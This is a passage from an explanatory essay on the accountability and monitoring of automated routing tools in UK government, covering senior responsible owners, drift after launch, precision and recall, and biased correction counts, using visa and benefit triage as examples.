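# Accountability for automated routing tools in government: senior responsible owners and the checks on a department's own monitoring

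## What a routing tool does and why someone must watch it after launch

A routing tool is software that sorts incoming cases and sends each one to a queue, a grade of official or a level of scrutiny, but does not grant or refuse anything. Government departments receive far more visa applications, benefit claims and letters than experienced staff could read closely, so they use routing tools to decide which ones get a close reading. Testing before launch shows whether a tool worked on the day of the test, but the applicants, the rules and the staff change afterwards, so someone must monitor the tool by measuring it repeatedly in live use.

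### One application, from arrival to decision

Suppose a dental nurse abroad applies for a visa to spend 26 days with her sister in Leeds. She earns the equivalent of £9,000 a year, has held her job for three years, expects to spend £1,400 on the trip and last visited Ireland six years ago. The nurse and the tool that sorts her application are invented, but the tool's rules resemble a set that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, adopted in August 2020. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) lists those rules. David Neal was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose job was to examine the Home Office's immigration work from outside.

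A clerk uploads the nurse's form, converts her income into pounds and runs the tool, which applies four yes-or-no tests:

- Has she travelled to the UK or Ireland in the past five years?
- Will the trip cost her no more than a tenth of her annual income?
- Has she been in work for the past two years?
- Will she stay for less than a month?

A file with three yeses goes to the simple queue, where a junior official decides it. The nurse gets only two, because her visit to Ireland is too old and £1,400 is nearly 16 per cent of her income. Her file therefore goes to the complex queue. Some days later an official one grade higher opens it, reads her bank statements, perhaps asks a colleague to verify her employer's letter, and grants or refuses the visa under the Immigration Rules. If the file had gone to the simple queue but looked more complex than that, the junior official could have moved it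 to the complex queue, which is known as re-routing.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

The nurse's tool runs on fixed rules that someone wrote down, so anyone with access can trace why a file went where it did. The Home Office's current visa tool, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), works similarly, matching application data against written lists of attributes and risk profiles.

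Developers train a classifier by giving it past cases with the correct labels. It picks up statistical patterns that link the text or data to the label, so nobody has to write the rule. A language model is a general-purpose text system that developers instruct in ordinary prose to choose a category, and a small change to the instruction or the model can change the choice. One tool may use both methods. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* describes how the Foreign Office's letter-sorting tool uses classifiers trained on a few hundred examples or fewer to pick out names and places, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assign each email a theme.

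Data protection law instead distinguishes decisions that a system takes alone from decisions in which it assists a person. *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, says a decision is of the first kind if a system makes it about a person, it has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. Since February 2026, people subject to such decisions have had specific rights, including the right to contest them. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that these rights do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

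Routing tools may make automated decisions of their own, although most seem only to assist an official who takes the final decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. Its page *What is ADM* describes a system that predicts patients' risk levels and triages them accordingly. The ICO counts that triage as automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement. On the same reasoning, the nurse's case contains two decisions, the official's about the visa and the tool's about the queue, and no person took part in the second. The law applies to the choice of queue only if its effect on her is significant enough.

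### The argument that a tool "only routes"

Departments tend to answer that the queue has very little effect. The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool, according to *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026), a later chief inspector's report. Canada's immigration department makes the narrower claim, in the Government of Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, that its tools can approve eligibility in the most routine cases but "don't refuse or recommend refusing applications". The UK government said in a December 2024 press release that trained staff still make the final decision. If a person reads every file and applies the same law whichever queue it came from, a sorting mistake should do no more than waste some staff time.

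This argument has some merit. Neal's inspectors examined 100 visitor visa files and in 81 were completely satisfied that the routing had not influenced the decision. In the other 19, the official had noted taking the routing outcome into account, which staff described as standard wording. But the argument concerns only the last step, and routing has most of its effect earlier.

Waiting time is the easiest effect to see. Neal found that, of the visitor applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officials decided 92 per cent of the non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50 per cent of the complex ones. Standard applicants in both groups pay the same fee. Complex files take longer to read, so the choice of queue cannot explain the whole gap. A better test would compare applicants just either side of the line between the two groups, such as the nurse and a colleague with identical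 circumstances whose trip cost £500 less.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the Canadian government's impact assessment of its visa triage tool with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They concluded that the assessment does not adequately capture how waiting affects people. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, delays disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, effects that the department's own assessment rates as moderate and reversible at most. People who post on visa forums are not a random sample, so the study is better evidence of the harm delay can cause than of how often it occurs.

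The queue also determines which official handles a file and how much time they have. For visitor visas, Tuckett reports that the junior grade receives five days of training and handles only non-complex files, while the grade above receives twelve days. Managers expect 35 to 80 decisions a day on non-complex files and 22 to 35 on complex ones. In a working day of seven and a half hours, the highest target allows under six minutes a file and the lowest about twenty. The inspectors accepted that CARS made the work more efficient but concluded that routing affects the level of scrutiny. However, 43 per cent of the 29,402 student applications that CARS routed as complex between March 2024 and April 2025 received no additional check or interview.

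The official's expectations are harder to determine, and they could bias the decision in either direction. Some junior officials who handled student visas told inspectors they felt that senior managers expected them to issue a visa for every non-complex application. Officials are supposed to re-route the exceptions, but at the time of Neal's inspection, the files a junior official re-routed did not count towards that official's daily target. By contrast, the Canadian immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that a high-risk flag makes officers more likely to look for reasons to refuse. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, acknowledged in its risk assessment for a sickness benefit tool that staff might simply accept the algorithm's suggestion. The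 ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

None of this measures how many decisions the label changes. Reading files afterwards cannot measure it either, because a case note records an official's reasons but not what the same official would have decided if the file had arrived in the other queue.

Applicants know when the department has refused them, but few know which queue they were in. Yameena Ansari, another Canadian lawyer, told New Canadian Media that there is no formal way to challenge a triage classification. Departments usually learn that a process has gone wrong through complaints and appeals, but these will rarely expose a bad sorting rule, so someone has to look for it.

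How closely a routing tool needs watching depends on what it sorts. The argument that a tool "only routes" is strongest for letters. The Foreign Office's tool handles about 30,000 emails a month. A member of staff sees each one after triage and can overwrite the label, and a mistake will usually mean a late or misdirected reply. By contrast, a mis-sorted visa application or benefit claim can make someone miss a family wedding or lose weeks of income. The software's sophistication is a poor guide to how much scrutiny it needs, since the letter sorter uses language models and the visa tool uses mostly written rules. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, which covers the template for publishing what algorithmic tools do, gives the example of software that turns images of handwriting into text. Using it in an archive matters little,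 but on application forms a failure to read some people's handwriting could affect their chances.

For a letter sorter, a named owner, a log of corrections and an occasional sample to test accuracy are probably enough. A tool that sorts claims also needs regular comparisons of waiting times and outcomes between groups of people, and an independent check by someone who neither runs the tool nor reports to the person who does.

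### How a sound tool goes wrong

First, the applicants change after a tool is launched. When pandemic travel restrictions ended, demand for visitor visas in some markets was up to 700 per cent above the Home Office's forecast, and many applicants had been unable to travel for two years. A test about travel in the past five years could then flag people only because they had stayed at home during the pandemic.

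The Home Office sensibly responded by extending the look-back period from five years to seven. The nurse's old trip to Ireland now counts, so her score rises to three and her file moves to the simple queue, though nothing about her has changed. But Neal found that the department had updated neither the published policy nor the equality impact assessment, which records how the tool may affect people with protected characteristics such as race, age or disability. Small edits also accumulate, so a test done at launch is a poor guide to how the tool works years later. CARS had 42 risk profiles at the end of 2022. By June 2025 it had over 200 for visitor visas alone, according to a senior manager.

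Suppliers make changes that the department did not ask for. Microsoft, whose platform underlies the Foreign Office's letter sorter, issues fixes and improvements weekly and a major release twice a year. Most of these updates will be harmless, but a classifier or language model can behave differently after one without any error message.

Staff learn to work around a tool they distrust. At one visa centre, Neal's inspectors saw allocators ignore the "non-complex" label on applications from certain locations and send them to higher-grade staff, because colleagues had so often re-routed similar files. The allocators may have been right, but the tool's recorded output no longer showed where applications went, so an analyst relying on it would have been wrong about how the centre handled them.

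A tool can also distort the evidence it relies on. CARS profiles draw partly on past refusals for false statements or documents. If officials check more documents in the complex queue, they will find more false ones there, and the resulting refusals may then seem to justify the profile. Campaigners alleged similar "feedback loops" in their 2020 legal challenge to an earlier Home Office tool.

The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* accounts for this kind of drift by advising departments to monitor continuously and hold formal reviews, preferably at least every quarter.

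### Who answers for the tool, and who judges it

Under the same framework, the Secretary of State is ultimately accountable for all of a British department's decisions, and a minister should agree to every significant automated one. The accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary (the department's most senior civil servant), answers personally to Parliament for the department's use of public money, and therefore for whether the tool was worth buying.

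The senior responsible owner (SRO) sits below them and is the named senior official who answers for the tool and its results. Under the UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, SROs are the primary risk owners and should ensure that a project meets a real need and remains viable. Operational managers run the queues and set the daily targets, so they are best placed to notice workarounds. Analysts write or tune the rules and measure the results. A supplier may build and maintain the software, and the contract can make it liable for some failures, but under the framework the public body remains responsible for the tool's outputs and their impacts.

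The people with detailed knowledge are at the bottom of this chain, far from those with authority at the top. An analyst may know that re-routing has doubled since spring, but the minister will hear of it only if several people in between think it worth passing on.

The people who watch a routing tool after launch include those with the most to lose if it fails. The evaluator, the person or team that measures whether the tool works and treats people fairly, often works for the senior responsible owner (SRO) or for a manager whose queues depend on it. At the Foreign Office, the letter sorter's SRO heads the office that uses it, and a project team monitors its performance. That arrangement is reasonable for letters but weak for visas or benefits, even if everybody involved is honest. The evaluator has to choose which errors to count, which groups to compare and whether to treat a bad month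 as a blip, all while knowing that the boss has promised savings. The SRO has a similar conflict, because they are charged with keeping the project viable but also ought to say when it should stop.

Official guidance encourages independent checks but does not require them. The 2023 framework calls for testing by someone properly qualified, "even independent if possible", and the 2025 one recommends independent reviews "where appropriate". An SRO with a deadline could satisfy both without commissioning an outside review.

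Leaving all the monitoring to outsiders would create a different weakness. Internal analysts hold the data, know which rules changed last month and can take measurements every week, whereas inspectors come rarely. Before Neal's inspection began in December 2022, the chief inspector had last examined the Home Office's visitor visa operation in 2017. Between the two inspections, the department withdrew one routing tool and introduced its replacement.

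## The senior responsible owner: duties, powers and limits

The role of senior responsible owner (SRO) comes from project management. British departments have had to appoint an SRO for each project or programme for more than twenty years. *Senior responsible owner*, a construction industry reference page from Designing Buildings, describes the SRO as the public sector's equivalent of the company director responsible for a project, with duties that are "strategic rather than day to day". The government later gave the same title to the people who answer for algorithms. The role came with a clear line of accountability, but also with some assumptions that suit a building better than a routing tool, chiefly that the work ends when the thing is finished.

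### Appointment, time and tenure

Government Project Delivery, the civil service body that sets standards for running projects, sets out the current rules for senior responsible owners in *About this guidance*. The latest revision dates from February 2026, according to the UK government's *Role of the senior responsible owner* (2019) page.

In the guide, an accountable person must justify decisions to someone with greater authority and cannot delegate or share that duty. A responsible person has some control over a task or an obligation to do it, and several people can be responsible for the same task. The SRO is accountable, which according to the guide includes having "yes and no authority and veto powers". They own the project's main risks and its business case, the written justification for spending the money. They also chair the project board and answer for whether the project delivers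 its promised benefits. If the reason for the project disappears, the SRO should consider stopping it. A project director handles daily management.

The SRO's appointment letter should record whom they answer to, how much of their time the job takes, how long they will hold it and what they can decide without asking anyone. The appointment should cover the project's whole life where possible, and otherwise run to a particular milestone. The rules are strictest for the Government Major Projects Portfolio, the list of the government's largest and riskiest projects. SROs for these projects are presumed to be full-time, and a department must justify anything less than half of the person's time before approval of the full business case.

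*Appointment as Senior Responsible Owner for the Service Modernisation Programme* (Schofield and Singh, 2026) sets such terms for a programme on the portfolio. Peter Schofield, permanent secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and Karina Singh, head of the government's project delivery profession, appointed Alexander Chaplin to the programme, which will change benefit services for about 20 million people. The job is full-time and lasts until the programme closes, which DWP plans for early 2031. Chaplin can approve £5 million of spending and can move milestones if the delay does not seriously affect the rest of the programme. Chaplin cannot stop the programme but can recommend that two boards pause or end it.

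Few SROs have that much time. The UK government's *NextGen Rating programme SRO appointment letter* appoints an SRO who does the job alongside other responsibilities, which may include being SRO for something else.

### Which owners answer to Parliament

Officials who appear before a parliamentary select committee normally speak for their minister. They follow guidance called the Osmotherly Rules, after the civil servant who drew up the first version in 1980. A revision in October 2014 made an exception for the SROs of major projects, who are "directly accountable to Parliament for the implementation of the project", according to the *Polar research SRO letter* from BEIS, the former business department. A committee can ask them to explain their own decisions, while the minister still answers for the policy.

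Since 1 April 2026 the rules have depended on which of three classes a project falls into. Government Project Delivery set them out in *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026) and *GPD-PN 04/26* (2026). The second document extended the duty to publish appointment letters to projects in the middle class.

| Class of project | Who appoints the SRO | Whom the SRO answers to | Appointment letter |
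|---|---|---|---|
| On the Government Major Projects Portfolio | The accounting officer and the government's head of project delivery | Parliament, personally, as well as the accounting officer and ministers | Compulsory and public |
| Departmental major project (needs Treasury approval but is not on the portfolio) | The accounting officer | Parliament, personally, as well as the accounting officer and ministers | Public if issued since April 2026 |
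| Any other project | The department | A senior colleague, typically a director general | Optional |

Many routing tools probably belong in the bottom row. According to Neal, the Home Office's visa tool, CARS, ran on a Microsoft Access database when the department introduced it in November 2021. Such software is unlikely to need Treasury approval by itself. Most of the criteria for approval concern money, such as whether a project exceeds the department's spending limit or commits the department to large payments in future years. A cheap tool could still qualify as "novel and contentious", but none of the criteria is about how many people a tool sorts or what happens to those it sorts wrongly. The owner of a tool that handles more than a million visa applications a year could therefore have no appointment letter and no personal duty to answer to Parliament. A committee could still question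 the minister or the permanent secretary, who will know far less about the tool.

Personal accountability can have gaps even in the top row. Chaplin's appointment took effect in April 2025, but the letter is dated 30 June 2026, and Chaplin's duty to answer to committees runs "from the date of this letter". Unless an earlier letter covered the interval, Chaplin held the post for more than a year without that duty.

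### How the role passed to algorithms

The project rules provide an SRO while a routing tool is being built, but not for the years it is then in use, because a project is by definition temporary. The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework*, first published in May 2021, addresses this by assigning an owner to the process instead. Under the framework, every major process or service that a department considers automating should have a senior owner who understands all of it, including the parts that people do. The owner is responsible for ensuring that the algorithm does not cause unintended harm, and everyone involved should presume that it could.

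The framework also contains several checks on the owner. Besides the minister's agreement to significant automated decisions, it requires approval from government lawyers. The quarterly reviews should examine the data, whether the policy's aim has changed and whether the oversight arrangements still work. The weakest check is on testing, which has to be independent only "if possible".

The ministerial sign-off rule has a gap that particularly affects routing tools. The framework covers software that only assists officials, but the sign-off rule applies where a system makes a significant decision. A department that believes its tool "only routes" can conclude that the tool makes no such decision and doesn't need a minister's sign-off.

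It is hard to say how much weight the 2021 framework still has in 2026. The government has not marked its page as withdrawn, and *Find data ethics guidance, standards and frameworks* still lists it. But that index is poor evidence that the framework is current, because it dates from January 2025 and also recommends government guidance on generative AI that a new document replaced the following month. The framework was last updated in November 2023, so its account of the law on automated decisions predates the changes of February 2026.

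The replacement, the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK government, 2025), tells departments to nominate an SRO who will be accountable for the use of AI in a specific project. It also tells them to nominate "one or more SROs" to monitor reports of harm and make changes throughout the system's life. Allowing more than one SRO is hard to reconcile with the project rules, which make one person accountable. The playbook also says that SROs should acquire the skills to understand AI's risks, and that the department should have a plan for keeping essential services running if it has to switch the system off.

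The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* followed in December 2025 and now seems to be the main document. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, written for civil service analysts, describes it as the "overarching government framework". The UK government's list of documents that the new framework complements includes the Playbook but not the 2021 framework. The new framework tells departments to name an "AI asset owner" responsible for a system's outputs, as well as an SRO, and describes it as essential that the people accountable have both the technical expertise and the authority to make changes.

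However, its description of the SRO's duties comes almost word for word from the project rules. Those duties are sensible for someone deciding whether to build a tool, but much less useful for judging whether a tool that has run for three years still treats people fairly. The older framework is also more demanding in places. It recommends a review at least every quarter, while the Playbook's principles call for "regular checks of the live tool", which a department could satisfy with one a year. All three documents are guidance, although they restate some legal obligations, such as the public sector equality duty. A department that wants a strong owner should keep following the 2021 framework on reviews and sign-off, whatever its formal standing.

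### A job description from the borders inspectorate

The borders inspectorate, known as ICIBI, has published a more practical description of what the owner of a running service does. An annex to Neal's 2023 report lists what inspectors expected of the Home Office "owner" of each immigration function. That person was accountable for:

- putting policies and processes into practice
- performance, using routinely collected data and agreed targets
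- resources, including staffing and skills
- risks, including a risk register, which is a running list of what could go wrong
- coordination within the Home Office and with other bodies
- monitoring and managing contractors
- dealings with applicants and their representatives

The list shows that much of the owner's job for a visa routing tool lies outside the software. Resources are one example. Neal's inspectors heard that junior officials had a target of 40 to 50 files a day and that officials one grade above had a target of 25. If a new rule moves 1,000 files a day from the simple queue to the complex one, the department needs 40 senior officials for work that 20 to 25 junior ones used to do. An owner who makes that change without a say in recruitment will create a backlog. The owner also needs to know what contractors can change without asking.

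The list has one serious omission, which is fairness between groups of applicants. The inspectorate has a separate equality statement and examines compliance with equality law, but an owner could meet every target on the list without comparing waiting times by nationality, unless somebody had put discrimination on the risk register.

ICIBI (2023), an updated edition published that August, kept these duties, but the inspectorate replaced the whole document on 10 February 2026, according to the update history in ICIBI (2018). Under ICIBI's *Inspection framework*, inspectors now ask for the "nominated senior responsible owners for each operational process", along with risk registers, the results of quality checks, and details of who approves, who assures and who has the final say. The Home Office must therefore name SROs for daily operations as well as for projects. The new framework no longer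 lists what those owners are responsible for, so the old list is still the better description of their duties.

### What the owner should demand after launch

Before launch, the SRO and the evaluator should agree in writing which results will trigger a review and which will stop the tool, because after launch people tend to treat whatever figure they have as normal. Re-routing is an example. Of the visitor applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, CARS had labelled about 3,620 as non-complex, and junior officials re-routed 529 of those, or nearly 15 per cent. Neal's inspectors accepted the need for such a step but called it double handling. The Home Office replied that it was "a sensible safeguard". Both descriptions are reasonable, but without an agreed figure nobody can say whether 15 per cent shows that the safeguard is working or that the tool is not.

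The SRO should also receive a regular report directly from the evaluator, without operational managers editing it first. For a tool that sorts visas or benefit claims, a monthly report is about right, with a formal review each quarter. The report should show each result beside its threshold and list anything the evaluator could not measure, since a missing comparison between groups is easy to mistake for a reassuring one. It should also include complaints, because SROs are responsible under the Playbook for monitoring reports of harm from the public.

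The third demand is a log of changes. The UK government's *AI governance* page, which updates the Playbook, calls for departments to establish who has authority to change a model's code, to test and document each update, and to be able to go back to the earlier version. For a tool with written rules, the log should cover edits to the rules too. Each entry needs a date, a reason, the approver's name, the test result and a note of whether anyone updated the equality impact assessment. When the Home Office extended its travel test from five years to seven, the note on the assessment would have been blank, and the SRO could have asked why. At the rate CARS gained risk profiles after 2022, new profiles alone would add roughly sixteen entries a quarter. No SRO will study each one closely, but they can read the list and pick three to question.

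The SRO also needs the power to suspend the tool, or the part of it that has gone wrong, without waiting for a board meeting, and to explain the decision to the board afterwards. Chaplin's power to recommend a pause is probably enough for a programme that runs until 2031, but it would be too slow for a routing tool. The Home Office received about 6,300 visitor applications on that one day in November 2022. At the same rate, if the board took ten working days to meet, another 63,000 would go through the tool in the meantime.

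A power to suspend a tool is of little use if the department cannot manage without it. The Central Digital and Data Office's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* groups a "kill-switch" with rollback, escalation and communications, and the contingency plan in the Playbook serves the same purpose. The Home Office managed without its earlier visa tool in August 2020, when it suspended the tool immediately and had clerks apply four written tests by hand. But travel restrictions had already cut the number of applications, so the switch would be much harder in a normal summer.

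The SRO should answer each adverse finding in writing, whether it comes from an analyst, an auditor or an inspector. The answer should accept or reject the finding, give reasons, and name who will act and by what date. The SRO may legitimately reject a finding, and written reasons let others judge that decision later. The Home Office already publishes responses to the chief inspector's recommendations, but an analyst who emails a concern has no such assurance of a response. Even a public warning may take years to have an effect. The chief inspector's 2017 report raised the concern that the earlier visa tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". The department withdrew the tool in 2020, after campaigners had gone to court.

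These demands work best together. Suppose the SRO for the dental nurse's routing tool has agreed to a review if junior officials re-route more than 10 per cent of simple files in a month, and to a suspension at 20 per cent. May's report puts the figure at 22 per cent. The log shows that on 3 May a manager raised the permitted cost of a trip from a tenth of the applicant's income to a fifth, to shorten the complex queue. The SRO restores the old limit that afternoon and leaves the rest of the tool running. Without the log, the department might have spent the summer retraining its junior officials instead. The evaluator then checks a sample of May's files for wrong decisions, and the SRO records what happened and who will approve such edits in future.

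### Where the role is weakest

An SRO may leave just as the tool starts sorting real cases. The project rules allow a department to end the appointment at a milestone, and launch is an obvious one. Former SROs remain accountable for the decisions they made, but someone else can take over responsibility for the benefits. Government Project Delivery notes that an SRO may also be the service owner, who looks after the finished service, but warns against confusing the two roles. A tool could therefore go live with a project SRO who is about to move on and a service owner who had no part in choosing it. The expectation that SROs spend half their time on the role applies only up to the full business case, although the guide tells departments not to assume they can cut the time after that. The simplest remedy is a second appointment letter for whoever owns the tool in use, taking effect before the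 first one ends.

SROs also change for ordinary reasons. The change history of the Department for Education's *DfE major projects* (2015) page records a new SRO for a further education building programme and two joint interim SROs for T Levels, a set of technical qualifications. These two entries don't show how common turnover is. For projects on the major portfolio, an SRO who wants to move to another central government post needs the consent of the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, which oversees the portfolio. The guide sets no equivalent requirement for small projects. A successor takes on the title at once without knowing why a threshold is 10 per cent, which is another reason to write the explanation down.

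Technical knowledge is a harder problem. New SROs must take a short course on the fundamentals of the role, and those in charge of the largest projects are expected to attend the Major Projects Leadership Academy. Both are courses in leading projects. An SRO should be able to ask what changed last month, which applicants wait longest and who checked the figures, even if they could not build a classifier themselves. An SRO who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one depends on the analyst whose work they are supposed to judge, so they need access to a second specialist who did not build the tool.

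The last weakness is the owner's stake in success. Under the project rules, an SRO must "champion the project" and win support for it, but also ensure that someone evaluates it properly. Personal objectives can add to the pressure. In their letter, Schofield and Singh ask Chaplin to help close a gap in DWP's funding by finding further opportunities within the programme. They also require honest and timely reporting, and Government Project Delivery wants the people above SROs to support those who are open about problems. Even so, an owner whose appraisal depends on savings should not decide whether a bad result matters.

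### The case for and against a single owner

The main argument for a single named owner is that when responsibility is shared, it is easy for nobody to act. The *Data and AI Ethics Framework* alone provides for data owners, data stewards, data custodians and AI asset owners, and a supplier may also be involved. If a tool starts sending too many applicants from one country to the complex queue, the data owner can say that the data is accurate, the supplier that the software works as specified, and the operational manager that staff are following the label, and all three may be right. An SRO cannot answer this way, because they are responsible for the whole result. Naming the SRO also gives analysts someone to report bad news to and outsiders someone to question, which is one reason published ATRS records include the SRO.

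The argument against is that the owner may be blamed for things they do not control. The business case for Chaplin's programme includes DWP's new technical architecture, but the department's chief digital and information officer is accountable for designing that architecture. The owner of a visa tool has even less control. A minister authorises closer scrutiny of certain nationalities, other managers set the daily targets, and the Treasury limits the number of staff. If the tool turns out to have treated people unfairly, a department could replace the SRO without changing any of these decisions.

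There is little evidence on how officials respond to this kind of pressure. Hayle, in *Experiencing accountability*, interviewed 47 senior officials about being accountable, and observed that few researchers had studied accountability from the manager's side, even though people often respond to troubled projects by demanding more of it from SROs. Personal exposure might make owners more careful, but it might equally make them reluctant to commission a study that could embarrass them.

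The second argument is a reason to give the owner more power, not to have no owner. If several people each control part of a tool, they will not monitor it better just because none of them is accountable for it. But the accounting officer should list each duty in the appointment letter with the power needed to carry it out, or the name of the person who holds that power. For a visa tool, the letter might let the SRO suspend any rule, require the head of operations to consult the SRO before changing the daily targets, and name the minister who authorises scrutiny by nationality. SROs can raise concerns with the accounting officer before they sign, and any duty listed without a power or a name is worth raising.

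## What to measure: performance and fairness in live use

The SRO in the dental nurse's case acted on the re-routing rate. This rate is easy to collect because the software already logs it, and it is good enough to warn of a problem. But it covers only one of the two kinds of mistake a routing tool can make, so it is a poor measure of how often the tool is wrong. An evaluator has to count both kinds, including mistakes nobody reports, and compare the results between groups of applicants.

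### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a visa tool sorts 10,000 applications in a month, and experienced officials then read every one and decide which really needed someone of their grade. The result might look like this:

| | Really complex | Really simple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marked complex | 1,600 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Tool marked simple | 400 | 6,600 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

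Accuracy is the share of all files that the tool sorted correctly, here 8,200 out of 10,000, or 82 per cent. That is only two percentage points more than a tool would score on the same files by marking every one simple, which would miss all the complex ones.

Precision is the share of files marked complex that really are complex, which here is 1,600 out of 3,000, or 53 per cent. Recall is the share of complex files that the tool marks as complex, which here is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80 per cent. Developers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The score is low whenever precision or recall is low, and here it is 0.64.

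The 400 files wrongly marked simple go to officials with little training and a high daily target. These officials may grant a visa that the rules don't allow, or refuse one because they misread an unusual document. If they spot the problem and re-route the file, the applicant still loses time. In Neal's figures for one day's visitor applications, 66 per cent of re-routed files took more than 15 working days, against 48 per cent of those marked complex from the start. The 1,400 files wrongly marked complex will mostly get the right decision, but late. They would also take one experienced senior official 56 days to decide, at the target of 25 files a day.

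Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If the department decides that a file wrongly marked simple does five times as much harm as one wrongly marked complex, the tool's mistakes add up to 400 × 5 + 1,400, or 3,400 units of harm. Suppose an analyst then makes the rules more cautious, so that the tool marks 4,000 files complex and catches 1,800 of the 2,000 complex files. Accuracy drops to 76 per cent, but harm also falls, to 200 × 5 + 2,200, or 3,200 units. With a weight below four, the original rules would have done less harm. Choosing the weight is a policy judgement, so the SRO should make it and write it down rather than leave it to whoever tunes the software.

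Real tools can have much more lopsided figures. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a public record from October 2025, describes a tool that reads about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. In 2024 its precision was 15.3 per cent and its recall 79.7 per cent. About five flags in six were false alarms, which DWP rightly regards as normal for such a rare event. If one message in a hundred is urgent, roughly the proportion in the data DWP used to build the tool, a tool that flagged nothing would be 99 per cent accurate. A false alarm takes a case manager a few moments to deal with. It is more worrying that the tool misses a fifth of urgent messages, which would be about 4,000 a month on the same assumption. Staff still answer those messages, but in the ordinary order.

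### Following the rules and having the right rules

A tool can send a file to the wrong queue because it misapplied its rules or because it correctly applied bad rules. These faults need different fixes, so the evaluator should test for each separately.

Checking whether the tool followed its rules is fairly mechanical. The evaluator applies the written rules by hand to the original application form and compares the answers. Neal's inspectors were mainly testing this when they judged that the Home Office's tool had correctly routed 96 files out of 100. The check has to start from the form because the data inside the tool may be wrong. If a clerk types the nurse's income as £90,000 instead of £9,000, her trip appears to cost less than 2 per cent of her income, and a check that used the tool's data would find that the tool had applied its rule correctly.

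It takes judgement to tell whether the rules pick out the right files. The tool followed its rules when it marked the nurse's file complex. But she has a steady job and a sister to stay with, and an experienced official might think that any trained junior could have decided her case in ten minutes. If hundreds of files are like hers, the limit on the cost of a trip is too strict, and testing the software will not show that.

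The evaluator needs a written definition of a complex file before anyone starts judging. It could be a file that cannot be decided properly without a check that a junior official may not order alone. Two experienced officials should judge some of the same files separately. If they agree on only 85 per cent of them, a score of 82 per cent for the tool may be as much the result of a vague definition as of bad sorting. Nearly all evaluation of a classifier is of this harder kind, because a classifier has no written rules that someone could apply by hand to check its results.

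Counting refusals as complex and grants as simple is not a reliable substitute for judging the applications, because plenty of refusals are straightforward and the official who refused may have seen the label. Later events are also an unreliable guide. An evaluator who scored a visa tool on overstaying would have no evidence about anyone the Home Office had refused. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in custody would have turned up for trial. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) applies the same idea to lenders, who see repayments only from the people they lend to.

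### Why re-routing counts mislead

Return to the 10,000 applications. Suppose junior officials spot 300 of the 400 complex files in their queue and re-route them, while senior officials report 20 of the 1,400 simple files in theirs. If the department assumes that the tool sorted every other file correctly, it gets these figures:

| Measure | From logged corrections | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 82% |
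| Precision | 99% | 53% |
| Recall | 91% | 80% |

Even careful officials in this example will report one kind of routing error more often than the other. A junior official who receives a complex file has to pass it on, because deciding it is outside the job. A senior official who receives a simple file can decide it, which is quicker than reporting the error. The visa process made this imbalance worse because re-routing, as Neal describes it, moved files only from simple to complex. A rule that wrongly sent thousands of people to the complex queue could run for years without producing one correction.

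The count also depends on how staff behave. At the Liverpool visa centre, junior officials told Neal's inspectors that they did not routinely ask a senior caseworker to approve an extra check, and just re-routed the file. Another official's instinct was to re-route any file that matched about three items on the list of risk indicators. At Croydon, a senior caseworker confirmed that a file was complex before it moved, which probably kept the number down. Junior officials at both centres rarely heard whether the files they had re-routed were in fact complex, so they had little chance to improve. The rate could double because new staff arrived, or halve because a manager tightened the procedure, without any change to the tool. An SRO should keep the 10 per cent trigger, but the reviewers then have to find out whether staffing, procedure or the tool was responsible.

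Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Doctors biopsy 75 of those patients and find disease in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91 per cent. But if the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have the disease, so the recall is 57 per cent. According to the paper's full title, such corrections are inadequate when there are few missed cases.

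*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* confirms that recall looks too high if people with positive results are more likely to be checked and unchecked people are left out of the calculation. DWP's message tool may have this problem. DWP trained it on flags from staff who had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so an urgent message without those words could count as non-urgent. If the 2024 figures are based on similar flags, the tool misses more than one in five urgent messages.

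### Re-judging a random sample blind

The remedy is to pick files by lottery instead of waiting for somebody to correct them. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) proposes something similar for hospital alerts, adding a random element to which patients' outcomes count so that the results hold for all patients. A routing tool is easier to deal with than a hospital alert, because the department still has the files from both queues and can read them again. The evaluator would:

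1. draw files at random from everything the tool sorted in the period, whichever queue they went to;
2. remove the tool's label, the case notes, the grade of the official and the decision;
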